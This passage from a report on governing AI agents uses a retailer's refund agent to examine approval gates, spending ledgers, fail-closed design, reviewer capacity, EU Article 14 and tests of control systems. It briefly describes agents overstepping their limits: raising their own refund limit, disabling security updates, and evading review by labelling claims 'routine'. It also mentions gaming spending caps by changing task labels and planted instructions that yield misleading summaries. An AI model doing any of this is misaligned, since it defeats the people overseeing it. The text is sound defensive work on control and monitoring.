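When Tallam's software modifies an action, the agent carries on as though it had proposed the new version. This is convenient when the change only affects a card reference, but risky when it affects a decision. If the agent proposes a $180 refund for a $150 pair of shoes and the software corrects the amount, the customer gets the right refund. The retailer should still count the original proposal as an error, or the agent's record will make its judgement look better than it is.

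Tallam bases escalation for approval on what an action does instead of which tool performs it. A refund, a credit and a free upgrade all give the customer something of value, so one approval rule can cover all three. Applied literally, this rule would send even a $5 credit to staff. To let small amounts through, the software has to add up what each customer has received, as it did for the ten coupons in Chen's test.

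Not every action can be rolled back. Tallam wants the operator to classify each action in advance as reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and to require explicit authorisation for irreversible ones. Under that rule, a card refund needs stronger checks before payment than store credit does.

### Checks that come after the event

Some controls react only to completed events. A circuit breaker, for example, trips after a set number of failures, so even the strictest one can't stop the first. If that failure is an email that gives a stranger a customer's address, the breaker can prevent only later disclosures. To prevent the first one, the software has to check each email before the agent sends it.

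Completed events are still useful as warnings. For example, after the agent reads a bank statement, the software can withdraw the agent's permission to email outsiders before it tries to send any email.

Wang wants the records to show whether a check could have prevented the action. His proposal gives each important action a certificate, which the software builds at five checkpoints. The software checks whether the action is admissible, opens a record, notes the agent's assumptions, obtains any approval needed and records the outcome. The certificate has the same form whether the action began as a typed command, a tool call or a step on a supplier's platform.

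The certificate also records how enforceable an approval was. Suppose a supplier's agent pays a refund at 2 p.m. and sends its records to the retailer at 6 p.m., when a manager marks the refund as approved. An ordinary log might show only "approved", but Wang's certificate would class the approval as "observe only", because the manager couldn't have stopped the payment. The retailer's own agent's payments wait at the gateway, so the certificate would show a gate before execution. The other two classes cover actions that another system controlled and actions that ran without a firm gate.

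This is a useful distinction, although "proof-carrying" promises a lot. Like any log, the certificate can't prove that the customer deserved the refund.

Wang tested the idea on his own implementation, using a protected benchmark of 24 cases expanded to 96 recorded runs on four types of agent software. Removing information about where data was going led the system to make worse decisions about how to route actions, such as whether to send them for review. Removing the integrity features made the proof records unstable but didn't change those decisions. The results show that the parts have different functions, but they don't show that the certificates prevent harm in practice.

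### What a stateless engine doesn't know

A stateless policy engine, like the one in Microsoft's toolkit, stores nothing between requests, so each request must include the relevant history. That history should come from software that the agent can't alter, such as the gateway.

Tallam argues that including history in every request harms accuracy and speed, so his decision-making component keeps its own memory. To avoid delays, he places the component beside the agent, either in the same program or in a separate one. The separate program is the better choice if Zou and colleagues are right about shared trust boundaries.

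This works well for the history of one case, but separate components running beside each of the retailer's 40 agent copies would still need a shared ledger of the day's refunds.

A stateless engine can use that ledger safely if the ledger makes the final check. Suppose $200 remains, and two copies propose refunds of $180 and $150 at the same moment. Both copies read version 812 of the ledger, and the engine approves both refunds. The ledger accepts the $180 reservation and moves to version 813. It then rejects the $150 reservation because that approval relied on version 812. The second copy has to reread the balance, which is now $20.

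On a busy day, many approvals would fail this way even with plenty of money left, because another copy had changed the ledger in the meantime. Version numbers are therefore better for complicated rules that the ledger can't evaluate than for a simple total, which it can check and reserve against in one step.

### When the identity service is down

If a check returns no answer, the software can refuse the action (failing closed), go ahead as though the check had passed (failing open), or limit the agent to read-only work. Tallam's architecture fails closed by default. The sample admission policy in the Kubernetes layout does the same, so the cluster rejects a change if it can't evaluate the rule.

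Tallam allows an exception for low-stakes actions, which may run before some checks finish and are rolled back if a check fails. The retailer shouldn't use this exception for card refunds, because it can rarely get the money back.

If the identity service goes down for an hour, signed tokens remain usable until they expire, so very short outages may go unnoticed, except that services can't look up withdrawn permissions. Once the tokens expire, failing closed is clearly better for the retailer than failing open. If it fails closed, about 14 refund decisions will wait, assuming they arrive evenly through the day, and one member of staff could handle them all in 42 minutes. If it fails open, the payment service will accept requests without verifying who sent them, and the retailer could lose whatever remains of the day's $20,000.

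Letting the agent continue read-only work can reduce the delay further. Podala Narasimha sorts tools into those that observe, those that propose and those that act. During the outage, the refund agent could still read orders and prepare proposals, but not act on them. Once the service recovered, the software would check each proposal again before paying.

Even read-only work needs a valid credential, so the retailer might issue one-hour tokens for viewing orders alongside its two-minute tokens for payments. However, a stolen viewing token would work for up to an hour. The fallback should also block outgoing messages, because an agent that can read personal data and send email can do serious harm without changing any records.

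Failing closed also has drawbacks. Anyone who can overload the identity service can stop refunds, and Tallam's threat model excludes such attacks. The problem is worse for an agent that repairs a cluster. If the gateway runs on that cluster, the fault the agent should repair may also take down the gateway. Running the gateway on a separate cluster makes this less likely, but engineers still need an emergency route that doesn't depend on the gateway.

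### When the spending ledger is stale

A stale ledger is more dangerous than a missing one because it still shows a plausible balance. Suppose the last update showed $7,150 left for the day. If all 40 copies relied on that figure without checking the ledger again, each could spend the same $7,150, for a total of $286,000.

The simplest response is to stop paying until the ledger is up to date. The retailer can continue briefly if it knows how fast money could have left since the last update:

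money certainly left = last known balance − (age of the balance × highest possible spending rate)

If the payment service limits all the copies combined to ten refunds a minute, at most $200 each, they can spend no more than $2,000 a minute. After two minutes, at least $3,150 must remain, so a $180 refund is safe. After three and a half minutes, the retailer can be sure of only $150 and should stop. The payment service has to enforce the rate limit itself because 40 separate limits inside the agents' programs would not give the same guarantee.

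An agent that only views orders can continue with an out-of-date balance, as long as its model use has a separate allowance. If the record of that allowance is also out of date, viewing orders incurs model charges that nobody is tracking.

### When the reliability data arrive late

Late reliability data usually call for a slower response. If Monday's audit results don't arrive, the agent is probably no worse than it was on Friday. Sending every claim to staff for a week would take about 117 hours. If the agent kept working alone and its error rate had risen to 3%, it would make about 70 errors instead of the 23 the target allows. Even if all the extra errors were undeserved refunds of average size, they would cost the retailer about $1,900.

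Failing open for a few days is therefore reasonable for ordinary refunds, provided the agent gains no new powers in the meantime. The retailer can give the audit evidence an expiry date, as with a credential. After seven days without new audits, staff could take over claims above $100, which would take 1 hour 40 minutes of staff time a day. If the agent's model or instructions have changed since the last audit, staff should take over those claims immediately.

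The software must also distinguish a missing report from a report of no errors. Tallam likewise requires audit records to show whether a record is missing or no action took place. If the retailer's software counted a missing audit as zero errors, the agent would appear to have its whole error budget left, and the schedule would give it the most freedom when nobody was checking its work.

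## Who sets the limits, reviews exceptions and answers for failures?

Software can enforce the $200 refund limit, the 99% target, the daily ceiling and the seven-day expiry of audit evidence, but a person has to choose each figure and answer for the result. If the retailer doesn't assign these decisions, whoever writes the configuration file will make them.

### An owner who doesn't control everything

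Each agent needs one named owner, with a deputy for holidays. At the retailer, this could be the head of customer service, who decides what the agent is for and hears from customers when it fails. A credential can name her as the agent's sponsor, but naming her helps only while she works there and has the power to stop the agent. If she leaves, the issuing service should stop renewing the agent's credentials until somebody takes over.

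Some decisions should belong to other people:

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Head of customer service | She knows the work |
| The error target | Head of customer service and finance together | A looser target saves staff time but costs money in wrong refunds |
| Whether the agent met the target | Auditors who report to neither of them | Nobody should mark her own work |
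| The refund and model-use limits | Finance | The money comes from its accounts |
| Raising a limit | The owner proposes it and finance approves it | Each can refuse |
| Stopping the agent | Any supervisor or engineer on duty | An hour's stop delays only about 14 decisions |
| Restarting the agent | The owner, after learning why it stopped | A hasty restart can repeat the failure |

The retailer should pay a wronged customer first and argue with its suppliers afterwards. It may recover little from them because suppliers often cap their liability, but a bond or insurance can cover some losses. Inside the company, wrong refunds should count against the customer service department's results, so that the person who asks for a higher limit also bears its cost.

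Naming an owner matters most when nobody can find the technical cause of a failure. Six national cyber security agencies describe such a case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Several agents each do a small part of the work of approving a payment, and the scattered logs don't show which one caused a mistake. Investigators may never find out, but a company that has named an owner can still know who must compensate the customer and decide whether the agents keep running.

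### Why the agent and its team shouldn't raise limits alone

An agent that can raise its own limit effectively has no limit, and it can misuse that power without bad intentions. The agencies give the example of an agent that must keep a system running for as long as possible, and disables security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, a refund agent that can change its own settings could raise its $200 limit to resolve a $350 complaint, either on its own or because a customer's message prompted it to.

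Letting an agent decide which cases need approval is almost as dangerous, because an agent that can avoid review by labeling a claim "routine" controls the limit in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want system designers or operators to decide when a person must approve an action, and would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

People face a similar temptation when their employer judges them only on output. Suppose audits have led staff to take over the 1,000 monthly claims above $100, and each costs $1.50 to handle. The customer service team could save $1,500 a month by giving these claims back to the agent. If the agent gets 2% of them wrong and each error costs $150, the retailer loses $3,000 and ends up $1,500 worse off, even though the team reports a saving.

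Telukunta and colleagues recommend that a central platform team, not the project team, enforce the controls. But they also recommend counting manual oversight as "toil", routine work that a company sets targets to reduce. This target makes sense if it leads to better tools for reviewers, but it creates the same bad incentive if the team can also meet it by sending fewer cases to review.

A shop with two employees can't divide the work among departments, but it could delay every limit increase by 24 hours and notify the other employee immediately. Either employee could lower a limit at once.

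### How many exceptions can people review?

Escalated cases usually take longer than a routine three-minute approval because the software couldn't settle them. If each takes ten minutes and the retailer escalates 3% of its 10,000 monthly decisions, staff need 50 hours a month to review 300 cases. At 30%, they need 500 hours to review 3,000 cases.

Approving all 10,000 refunds by hand would also take 500 hours, so the agent would save no staff time. The escalation rate is therefore worth measuring alongside the error rate in any test of the system.

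The monthly total also doesn't show daily spikes. On an ordinary day, 3% of 333 decisions is ten cases, which take one reviewer 1 hour 40 minutes. If the courier's system fails and the rate rises to 30%, about 100 cases arrive and need nearly 17 hours. A reviewer with six hours a day for them will finish 36 and leave 64. Once the courier recovers, she can review 26 old cases a day on top of the ten new ones, so the backlog from a one-day fault takes about two and a half more days to clear.

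### Can anyone measure the CASE oversight condition?

Telukunta and colleagues turn the problem of capacity into a condition that a company must meet before it deploys agents:

*V*human × *G* ≥ *V*agents

*V*agents is the number of different situations the agents can create, *V*human is the number their human supervisors can handle unaided, and *G* is the gain from tools such as automatic sorting and summaries. The condition must hold when *V*agents is at its peak, and any shortfall should block deployment.

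The idea comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose Law of Requisite Variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. For example, a reviewer who can only approve or decline a refund can't properly help a customer who needs a replacement, no matter how much time the reviewer has.

The CASE paper also states the requirement in terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

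*H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *O*)

Here *A* is the agents' behaviour and *O* is the oversight system's response. The right-hand side is how much the responses reveal about the behaviour. Under the standard definitions, this can never exceed *H*(*O*), so every oversight system satisfies the inequality. Even a reviewer who approves everything passes, because both sides are zero. This version can't distinguish good oversight from bad, so the practical test has to use the first version.

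The retailer can approximate the first condition by counting cases. Its reviewer can handle 36 cases a day. If automatic summaries cut the time per case from ten minutes to four, *G* is 2.5 and she can handle 90. The courier failure produces 100 cases, so the retailer falls short by ten and needs more reviewers, better tools or a lower peak.

But a count of cases measures the team's workload without showing how varied the cases are. The courier failure may produce 100 copies of one problem, which a manager could settle with a single decision. Ten claims in a language that nobody on the team reads would take less time, but the team couldn't handle them. The retailer could list the types of case it expects and name someone able to handle each, although agents will also produce cases that aren't on the list. Telukunta and colleagues concede that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate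 precisely, and propose approximating it from operating data. Their worked example calculates a company's maturity score but doesn't calculate its oversight capacity.

The gain from review tools is uncertain too. In one of the paper's own scenarios, a planted instruction leads agents to produce misleading summaries, which human reviewers then approve. A tool that makes a reviewer 2.5 times faster may speed up her mistaken approvals just as much, so each summary should link to the original evidence.

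Their study of 62 documented agent failures suggests that oversight deserves attention. It classified weak supervision as a contributor to 43 of them but the primary problem in only two. Language models did the initial classification and the first author settled disagreements, so these counts are indicative at best. For now, the condition is more useful as a reminder to have enough staff for the worst day than as something an auditor could certify.

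### Approvals in a hurry

When 100 cases arrive and the reviewer has six hours, she can clear the queue by spending 3.6 minutes on each instead of ten. The retailer will have a record that a person approved every refund, but no record of how carefully she checked. People also tend to rely too much on a computer's recommendation, which is called automation bias. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

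The retailer can reduce hurried approvals by letting cases wait. If nobody answers a request in time, the software should leave the refund unpaid and tell the customer about the delay. Declining a refund should also take no more effort than approving it. If approving takes one click and declining requires a written explanation, tired reviewers will approve more refunds.

The retailer could also mix a few old cases with known errors into the queue. If a reviewer approves eight out of 20 undeserved refunds, her approval provides little protection, and the retailer should look at her workload before blaming her. Telukunta and colleagues suggest making actions wait for approval only in high-consequence cases, and running quarterly drills in which staff practise overriding and stopping agents. In their experience of running agent platforms, override procedures became less dependable when nobody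 practised them, though they give no measurements.

### An approval for one action

Suppose a reviewer approves "a refund for order 4471". The agent could pay $180, discover that shipping cost another $10, and pay $190 under the same approval. It might also pay twice. Podala Narasimha wants the system to authorise each tool call based on its arguments (the specific values in the request) and to link each action to the person who requested it, the prompt and the approval.

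For this refund, the approval should cover $180, order 4471, the card that paid, and one payment before 11:00. The software can calculate a fingerprint of these details for the reviewer to sign as the approval. Just before sending the payment, the payment service recalculates the fingerprint from the actual request. If the agent has changed the amount or the card, the fingerprints don't match and the service stops the payment. The service also marks the approval as used, so the agent can't reuse it.

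The reviewer's screen must show the details from the tool call itself. If it shows only the agent's description, the agent could describe one refund and submit another, and the reviewer would have approved a refund she never saw.

The expiry time matters because facts change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision when a system checks permissions only at start-up. An approval that lasts an hour can also go stale before it expires. If the courier reports at 10:20 that the parcel arrived, the software should cancel the approval immediately rather than wait until 11:00.

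Approving each action separately can overwhelm reviewers when many cases have the same cause. If a warehouse fire destroys 50 parcels worth $40 each, spending ten minutes reviewing each refund would take more than eight hours. A manager could instead approve one refund of up to $40 for each of the 50 listed orders, with the approval expiring at 5 p.m. The agent could then refund only those orders, for at most $2,000 in total.

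### What the six cyber agencies recommend

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent doesn't clearly fit that description, since it reads home addresses and pays out money. The agencies set no dollar threshold, but they recommend starting with limited access and adding autonomy in stages. The retailer could begin with an agent that only proposes refunds, then let it pay small ones.

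The agencies want each organisation's policies to define who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. They say people should approve high-impact actions in advance, and they suggest checkpoints for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend using separate agents for coordinating, reading and acting, with an expiry time on any authority passed between them.

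They suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and having a person also approve high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents is less reliable than it sounds, because copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes. A fixed rule or an outside record, such as the courier's, is a better check where one exists.

The agencies report no tests of how well these measures work and don't estimate how many approvals a person can handle. They also say that the guidance isn't legal advice and that they accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

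### Article 14 and its new dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

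The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt "in a safe state". An agent's stop procedure therefore has to finish or undo any transaction in progress, which cutting the power alone would not do.

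Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

The right to override an output is simple to provide when software only makes recommendations, but an agent may have acted before anyone sees the output. The system therefore has to pause before any action that is hard to reverse, such as a card refund, so that people have a real chance to override it.

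Telukunta and colleagues propose their capacity condition as a test of compliance with Article 14, but the article contains no such formula. A company could have plenty of reviewers and still fail to comply because its stop button doesn't work.

Their paper, dated 12 August 2026, also gives August 2026 as the date from which authorities can enforce Article 14. That date was already out of date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July. The official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces, sets two new dates for the high-risk requirements:

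| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are part of, products under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The first group includes certain uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that not every AI system in those sectors is high-risk. A retailer's ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent it uses to rank job applicants could well be.

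If a company starts using a high-risk system before the relevant date, the requirements apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amended provision doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant change, which could matter a great deal for software whose suppliers release new models every few months.

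### What remains voluntary

Most of the arrangements in this section are voluntary for a refund agent outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. The Act doesn't require the retailer to separate the people who set limits from those who benefit from them, to tie approvals to exact amounts, or to calculate how much its reviewers can handle. The cyber agencies' guidance is advice, although a business customer or an insurer could make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract.

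Since February 2025, the AI Act has required companies that provide or use AI systems, whether high-risk or not, to address their staff's AI literacy. According to the Future of Life Institute page, the Omnibus softened this duty, so companies must take measures to support staff in learning about AI but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The retailer would therefore have to help its reviewers understand the refund agent, but this duty wouldn't require it to give them ten minutes per case.

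EU data protection law applies alongside the AI Act. If the refund agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer still has duties under that law, even if the agent wasn't high-risk or a reviewer had approved the message.

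## How can such a system be tested against its stated goals?

The retailer wants to know who paid each refund, prevent wrong ones and stay within its limits. To find out whether its controls achieve this, it has to turn each aim into something it can count:

| Aim | Measure | Test at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Know who acted | Correct attribution | Give an auditor the records of 100 test refunds and count how often she names the right copy and manager |
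| Withdraw authority | Time to revoke | Time from the manager's decision to the last action that still succeeds |
| Prevent harm | Harmful actions prevented | Submit undeserved claims and count those the agent doesn't pay |
| Repair harm | Recovery achieved | Of the harmful actions that go through, count those the system reverses |
| Stay within limits | Overspending | Compare the suppliers' bills with the limits |
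| Use what the limits allow | False denials by the spending check | Count refused calls that would have fitted within the limit |

An attribution test needs cases with known answers. The tester can start copy 17 of an agent under a particular manager's authority and have it pay a test refund, then ask the auditor who was responsible. A missing record counts as a wrong answer.

For revocation, the slowest case matters more than the average. If 99 withdrawals take effect in two seconds and one takes 15 minutes, the average is only 11 seconds, but the hijacked copy described earlier could still pay out $18,000 in the slow case.

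For the system as a whole, the retailer should also report legitimate tasks completed, false denials, escalation rate, delay and cost per completed task. It should report more than one figure for delay. If 97% of customers get an answer in two seconds and 3% wait a day for staff, the median delay is two seconds and the mean is 43 minutes.

### A perfect safety score for doing nothing

Software that refuses every refund never pays a wrong one, so counting wrong payments is not enough to test the system. This example compares four versions of the retailer's system on 1,000 test claims of $40 each, 40 of them undeserved. Model use costs $0.20 per claim. Staff make no mistakes and cost $1.50 for a routine approval or $5 for a harder, escalated case.

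| Version | Wrong refunds, of 40 | Legitimate refunds, of 960 | Cases sent to staff | Cost per legitimate refund, including wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 40 | 960 | 0 | $1.88 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | No refunds to divide by |
| Send everything to staff | 0 | 960 | 1,000 | $1.77 |
| Selective controls | 20 | 945 | 30 | $1.22 |

Refusing every request and sending every request to staff tie for the fewest wrong refunds, but they differ in the other columns. Selective controls look mediocre on safety but cost the least per legitimate refund, although they wrongly deny refunds to 15 customers. If each wrong action leaked a home address instead of losing $40, the retailer might reasonably prefer to pay to send every request to staff.

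Spending figures can mislead in the same way. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a test by the security company Forcepoint, in which a planted source kept suggesting new topics to a research agent. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With limits, it made one call for $0.02. Forcepoint chose both the 500-call cap and the price per call for the demonstration, so the size of the saving doesn't generalize to other systems. A user would also want to know whether the cheaper agent answered the question, because otherwise the $0.02 was wasted.

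### Testing the checks without an agent

The simplest tests send prepared requests straight to the software that checks them. Tallam tested his policy engine this way, which produced the delegation results described earlier. He also found that each decision took a few millionths of a second and that his audit log exposed tampering as designed. This timing covers only the engine's own work, not the delay a customer would notice if a case went to staff.

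Tallam wants evaluations to treat safety and usefulness as joint goals, but his own measurements so far show only that the engine follows its definitions. He leaves testing the full architecture on a live agent benchmark as the next step, so his results don't show how many legitimate tasks it would let agents finish.

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) used a similar method to test a program that checks agents' actions on a developer's own computer and allows them, denies them or asks the user. Aravind wrote both the program and the test, in which a script submitted 14 tool calls and compared each decision with the expected one. Thirteen matched, and the average decision took 0.198 milliseconds.

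The mismatch was a command to delete a temporary folder. AgentWall should have asked the user, but a rule meant to protect the whole disk matched the beginning of the command and blocked it. Aravind reasonably considers this imprecision rather than a safety failure, but it is a false denial for someone who needs the folder deleted.

The set of test calls is too small and too carefully chosen to give an error rate. Only three of the first 12 were harmless calls that AgentWall should simply allow. It allowed all three, but this is little evidence of how often it would interrupt normal work. The test is more useful as a checklist that developers can rerun after changing a rule.

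### Prevention, and when the clock starts

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) tests a more complete system with live agents. Five agents handled orders for an online shop, using personal data about EU citizens. The researchers misconfigured one agent so that it broke a rule about where the data may go. In each of ten runs, they planted 25 violations, including missing consent and unauthorised access, among 500 synthetic operations.

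Their prototype reads records of what the agents do and responds in five degrees, from allowing an operation to isolating the agent. They compared it with four other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly acted against |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard with no automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Access rules written in Amazon's Cedar language | 76.8% | 2.5% |
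| Separate checks at each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| The prototype | 98.3% | 0.9% |

The prototype records the whole route that data takes between agents and can apply the EU rule to it. For example, the order agent might pass a customer's address to the shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each transfer looks acceptable if the check has no record of where the address came from.

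But the researchers didn't give this information to the other four arrangements. The comparison therefore shows that information about the route helps. It doesn't show that the researchers' way of enforcing rules is better than a gateway with the same information.

The dashboard had no automatic enforcement, yet it reportedly prevented 27.1% of violations. Either something else stopped them or the measure counts more than blocking, and either could also have raised the prototype's score. In a separate test, the researchers report preventing 99.92% of violations when only 0.1% of operations were violations. Ten runs of 1,000 operations would then include only ten violations in total, so the prevention rate would have to be a multiple of 10%.

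The reported delays are harder to apply to a payment. The prototype took a median of 8.4 milliseconds to detect a violation and 127 milliseconds to act on it, both measured from the end of the logged operation. But the researchers define prevention as blocking an operation before it finishes. That definition is consistent with the measurements only if the log covers an earlier step, such as handing over an address, and the software then stops the next one. If the logged operation is the refund itself, the money has left before timing begins. The retailer should start timing when the agent requests the payment, and separately count how many bad payments the software blocks before the money leaves.

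False alarms, like auditors' mistakes, matter most when real violations are rare. If ten of the retailer's 10,000 monthly actions were violations, a 0.9% false-alarm rate on the other actions would cause about 90 unnecessary interventions, compared with at most ten useful ones. Violations were far more common in the test, at one operation in 20.

Pathak and Jain also tested altered versions of their own system, which tells us more about how it works than the comparison with rivals does. When they replaced the graduated responses with a choice between allowing and denying, mistaken interventions rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because the software had to deny doubtful cases that it would otherwise have flagged. When attackers forged activity records, 1.3% of the attacks succeeded if the software refused unverified high-risk operations, and 18.4% succeeded if it allowed them. Refusing these operations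 reduced availability by 8.2%.

The tests with 25 and 50 agents were less realistic than the smaller ones because the researchers generated activity records instead of running live models. At 50 agents, the slowest 1% of checks took at least 224 milliseconds. That delay would be fine for a refund, but the test didn't measure how 50 real agents would behave together.

### Harm that begins after approval

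A check before an action can't catch a danger that appears later. This is a bigger problem for robots than for refunds, because somebody may walk into a robot's path after it has started a safe movement. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer for such agents and reports 1,000 randomised trials in simulation.

The layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, it reduced how often the agent carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2% of cases. It recovered in 90.7% of cases while following its rules. Qin and colleagues designed both the system and the evaluation, and used no physical robots in these trials.

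The evaluation compared the layer with five alternatives. All the methods that checked actions beforehand did so equally well, so the layer's 96.2% isn't an advantage over them. During execution, the layer detected 61.3% of problems and the alternatives detected none. Only the layer kept monitoring after an action began, so their zero follows from the choice of alternatives. The 61.3% is more useful because it shows that continuous monitoring missed more than a third of problems even in a simulation its designers controlled.

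The retailer can test separately whether the system prevents harm and whether it recovers from it. A tester could change the facts after the agent has begun a case, for example by having the courier report at the last moment that the parcel arrived. The tester would then record whether the agent stopped, whether the software cancelled the replacement parcel, and whether the customer ended up with both the parcel and the money.

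### Counting documented failures

Real incidents have the advantage of not being staged for a test. Telukunta and colleagues conducted three studies of public evidence to support their CASE framework. Its four layers are the single agent, groups of agents, human supervision and the operation of the whole fleet.

The first study covers the 62 failures mentioned earlier, mostly from the AI Incident Database, company reports and researchers' disclosures. Of these, 51 (82%) were classified as having problems at more than one layer, which fits the argument that a company shouldn't rely on one kind of control.

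But the percentage depends on how the language models applied the labels. When the same model applied them under two versions of the instructions, agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa. When a model from another company applied them, agreement fell to 0.643, and settling the disagreements initially added 13 incidents to the collection. The second comparison is the better check because the same model is likely to produce similar labels each time.

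Telukunta and colleagues assigned each failure mainly to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. They put 52 of the 62 failures under the single agent and only nine under groups or human supervision. They had expected more in those two layers, and acknowledge that their rule pushes cases towards the single-agent layer. The study doesn't test whether adding controls at the other layers would have prevented any of the failures. Its incidents are still a good source of test cases, especially the many in which planted instructions misdirected an agent.

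The second study classified 22 tools for running agents, using their public documentation. Three partly covered interactions within groups of agents, and none covered them fully. Nobody ran the tools, so the results reflect what suppliers describe, not how well the tools work. A buyer who has one product for blocking bad requests and another for monitoring may still have no way to track how errors spread between agents.

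The third study scored 35 company deployments and placed all of them in the lowest of five bands. A deployment's score is 60% its weakest layer's score plus 40% the average of all four layers, and the second band starts at 0.25. Twenty-eight deployments scored 0.25 on three layers and zero on the fourth, which covers groups of agents, so their combined score is 0.4 × 0.1875 = 0.075. With a zero in one layer, a deployment would need to average about 0.83 on the other three to leave the lowest band.

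The formula only partly explains the result. A plain average would also leave those 28 deployments below 0.25, although it would raise the best deployment from 0.125 to about 0.31, which is in the second band. The larger problem is that the researchers counted a missing description as a missing control. Companies rarely publish security details, so the scores reflect what they disclose at least as much as what they do.

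Telukunta and colleagues also calculate from the 35 zeros that fewer than 8.6% of similar deployments have any control over groups of agents. That calculation requires a random sample and full disclosure, and the study has neither. They present the three studies as support for the framework's structure and not as precise measurements, which is about the strongest claim the studies can support.

### Revoking a parent while its sub-agent waits

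The retailer can learn more about its own system by breaking something on purpose. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, did this with a small insurance claims agent on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. He asked the agent to open a salary file it had no permission to read, and the model declined. He then bypassed the model and tried to read the file himself, and the storage service blocked the request. Only the second attempt tests the permission, because the model might try to open the file next time.

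Wiggers then withdrew the agent's access to the claims files while it was running. He tried a read every ten seconds, and six more succeeded before the service began refusing them at 60 seconds. This was only one run, and Microsoft warns that such changes can take up to ten minutes. At the rate in the earlier example, a hijacked refund agent could pay out $1,200 in one minute and $12,000 in ten. To stop an agent at once, Wiggers recommends a control in the path of each request, and his gateway refuses model calls from agents on a blocklist.

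A harder drill, which he quotes from an online discussion, is to revoke a parent agent's access while its sub-agent has an action waiting. The retailer could run it with a queued refund like the one described earlier:

1. The refund agent approves a $150 test refund and places it in the payment agent's queue.
2. The tester holds the queue so that the refund can't leave.
3. The manager withdraws the refund agent's authority.
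4. The tester releases the queue.
5. The tester checks the payment provider's test account for a payment.

The system passes if no money leaves, the $150 reservation returns to the day's allowance and the case goes to staff. The tester should check the provider's account because the agents' logs may be wrong. She should also queue a refund from an agent that still has its authority and confirm that it goes through, because otherwise a broken queue could pass the drill.

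The manager needs to withdraw authority at different times, such as just before the refund enters the queue, while it waits, or just after the payment service's last check. In the last case the refund will still be paid, and the drill measures the time between the check and the payment. If the manager withdraws authority before the last check in 300 trials and no refund is paid, that would suggest a failure rate below 1%, as with 300 clean audits.

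Stopping a whole group requires its own test. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents told to stop have lost their access and stopped all activity. It argues that organisations must run the drill with agents working as a team. At the retailer, the tester would stop all 40 copies during a busy hour, then look for scheduled jobs and retries that keep running. She could also stop only the refund agents and see whether another agent takes over their unfinished work.

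The retailer should similarly test its spending limits by trying to get round them. Wiggers's gateway allows each task 25,000 tokens an hour and identifies the task by a label that the agent's program sends. If the program changed the label halfway through, it would get a fresh allowance. The gateway also limits each agent to 10,000 tokens a minute, but that still permits 600,000 an hour, 24 times the limit for one task. Changing the label during a drill would show the retailer whether it needs to issue labels from somewhere the agent can't alter.

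### Deleting a rule on purpose

A system can pass every test even when a control is broken, if the tests never exercise that control. To check for this, a developer can delete one enforcement rule from a copy of the system and rerun all the tests, at least one of which should then fail.

The retailer's software compares the day's refunds with the $20,000 ceiling. If every test day contains only a few small refunds, all the tests will still pass after the developer deletes that comparison. The retailer then needs a test that submits 101 refunds of $200 and checks that the software stops the last one. Sometimes the tests still pass because another rule blocks the same action, and the retailer can then decide whether it wants the duplicate.

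This exercise would also expose declared limits that nothing enforces, because a developer who tried to delete the enforcement would find none. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this problem six times in their own work.

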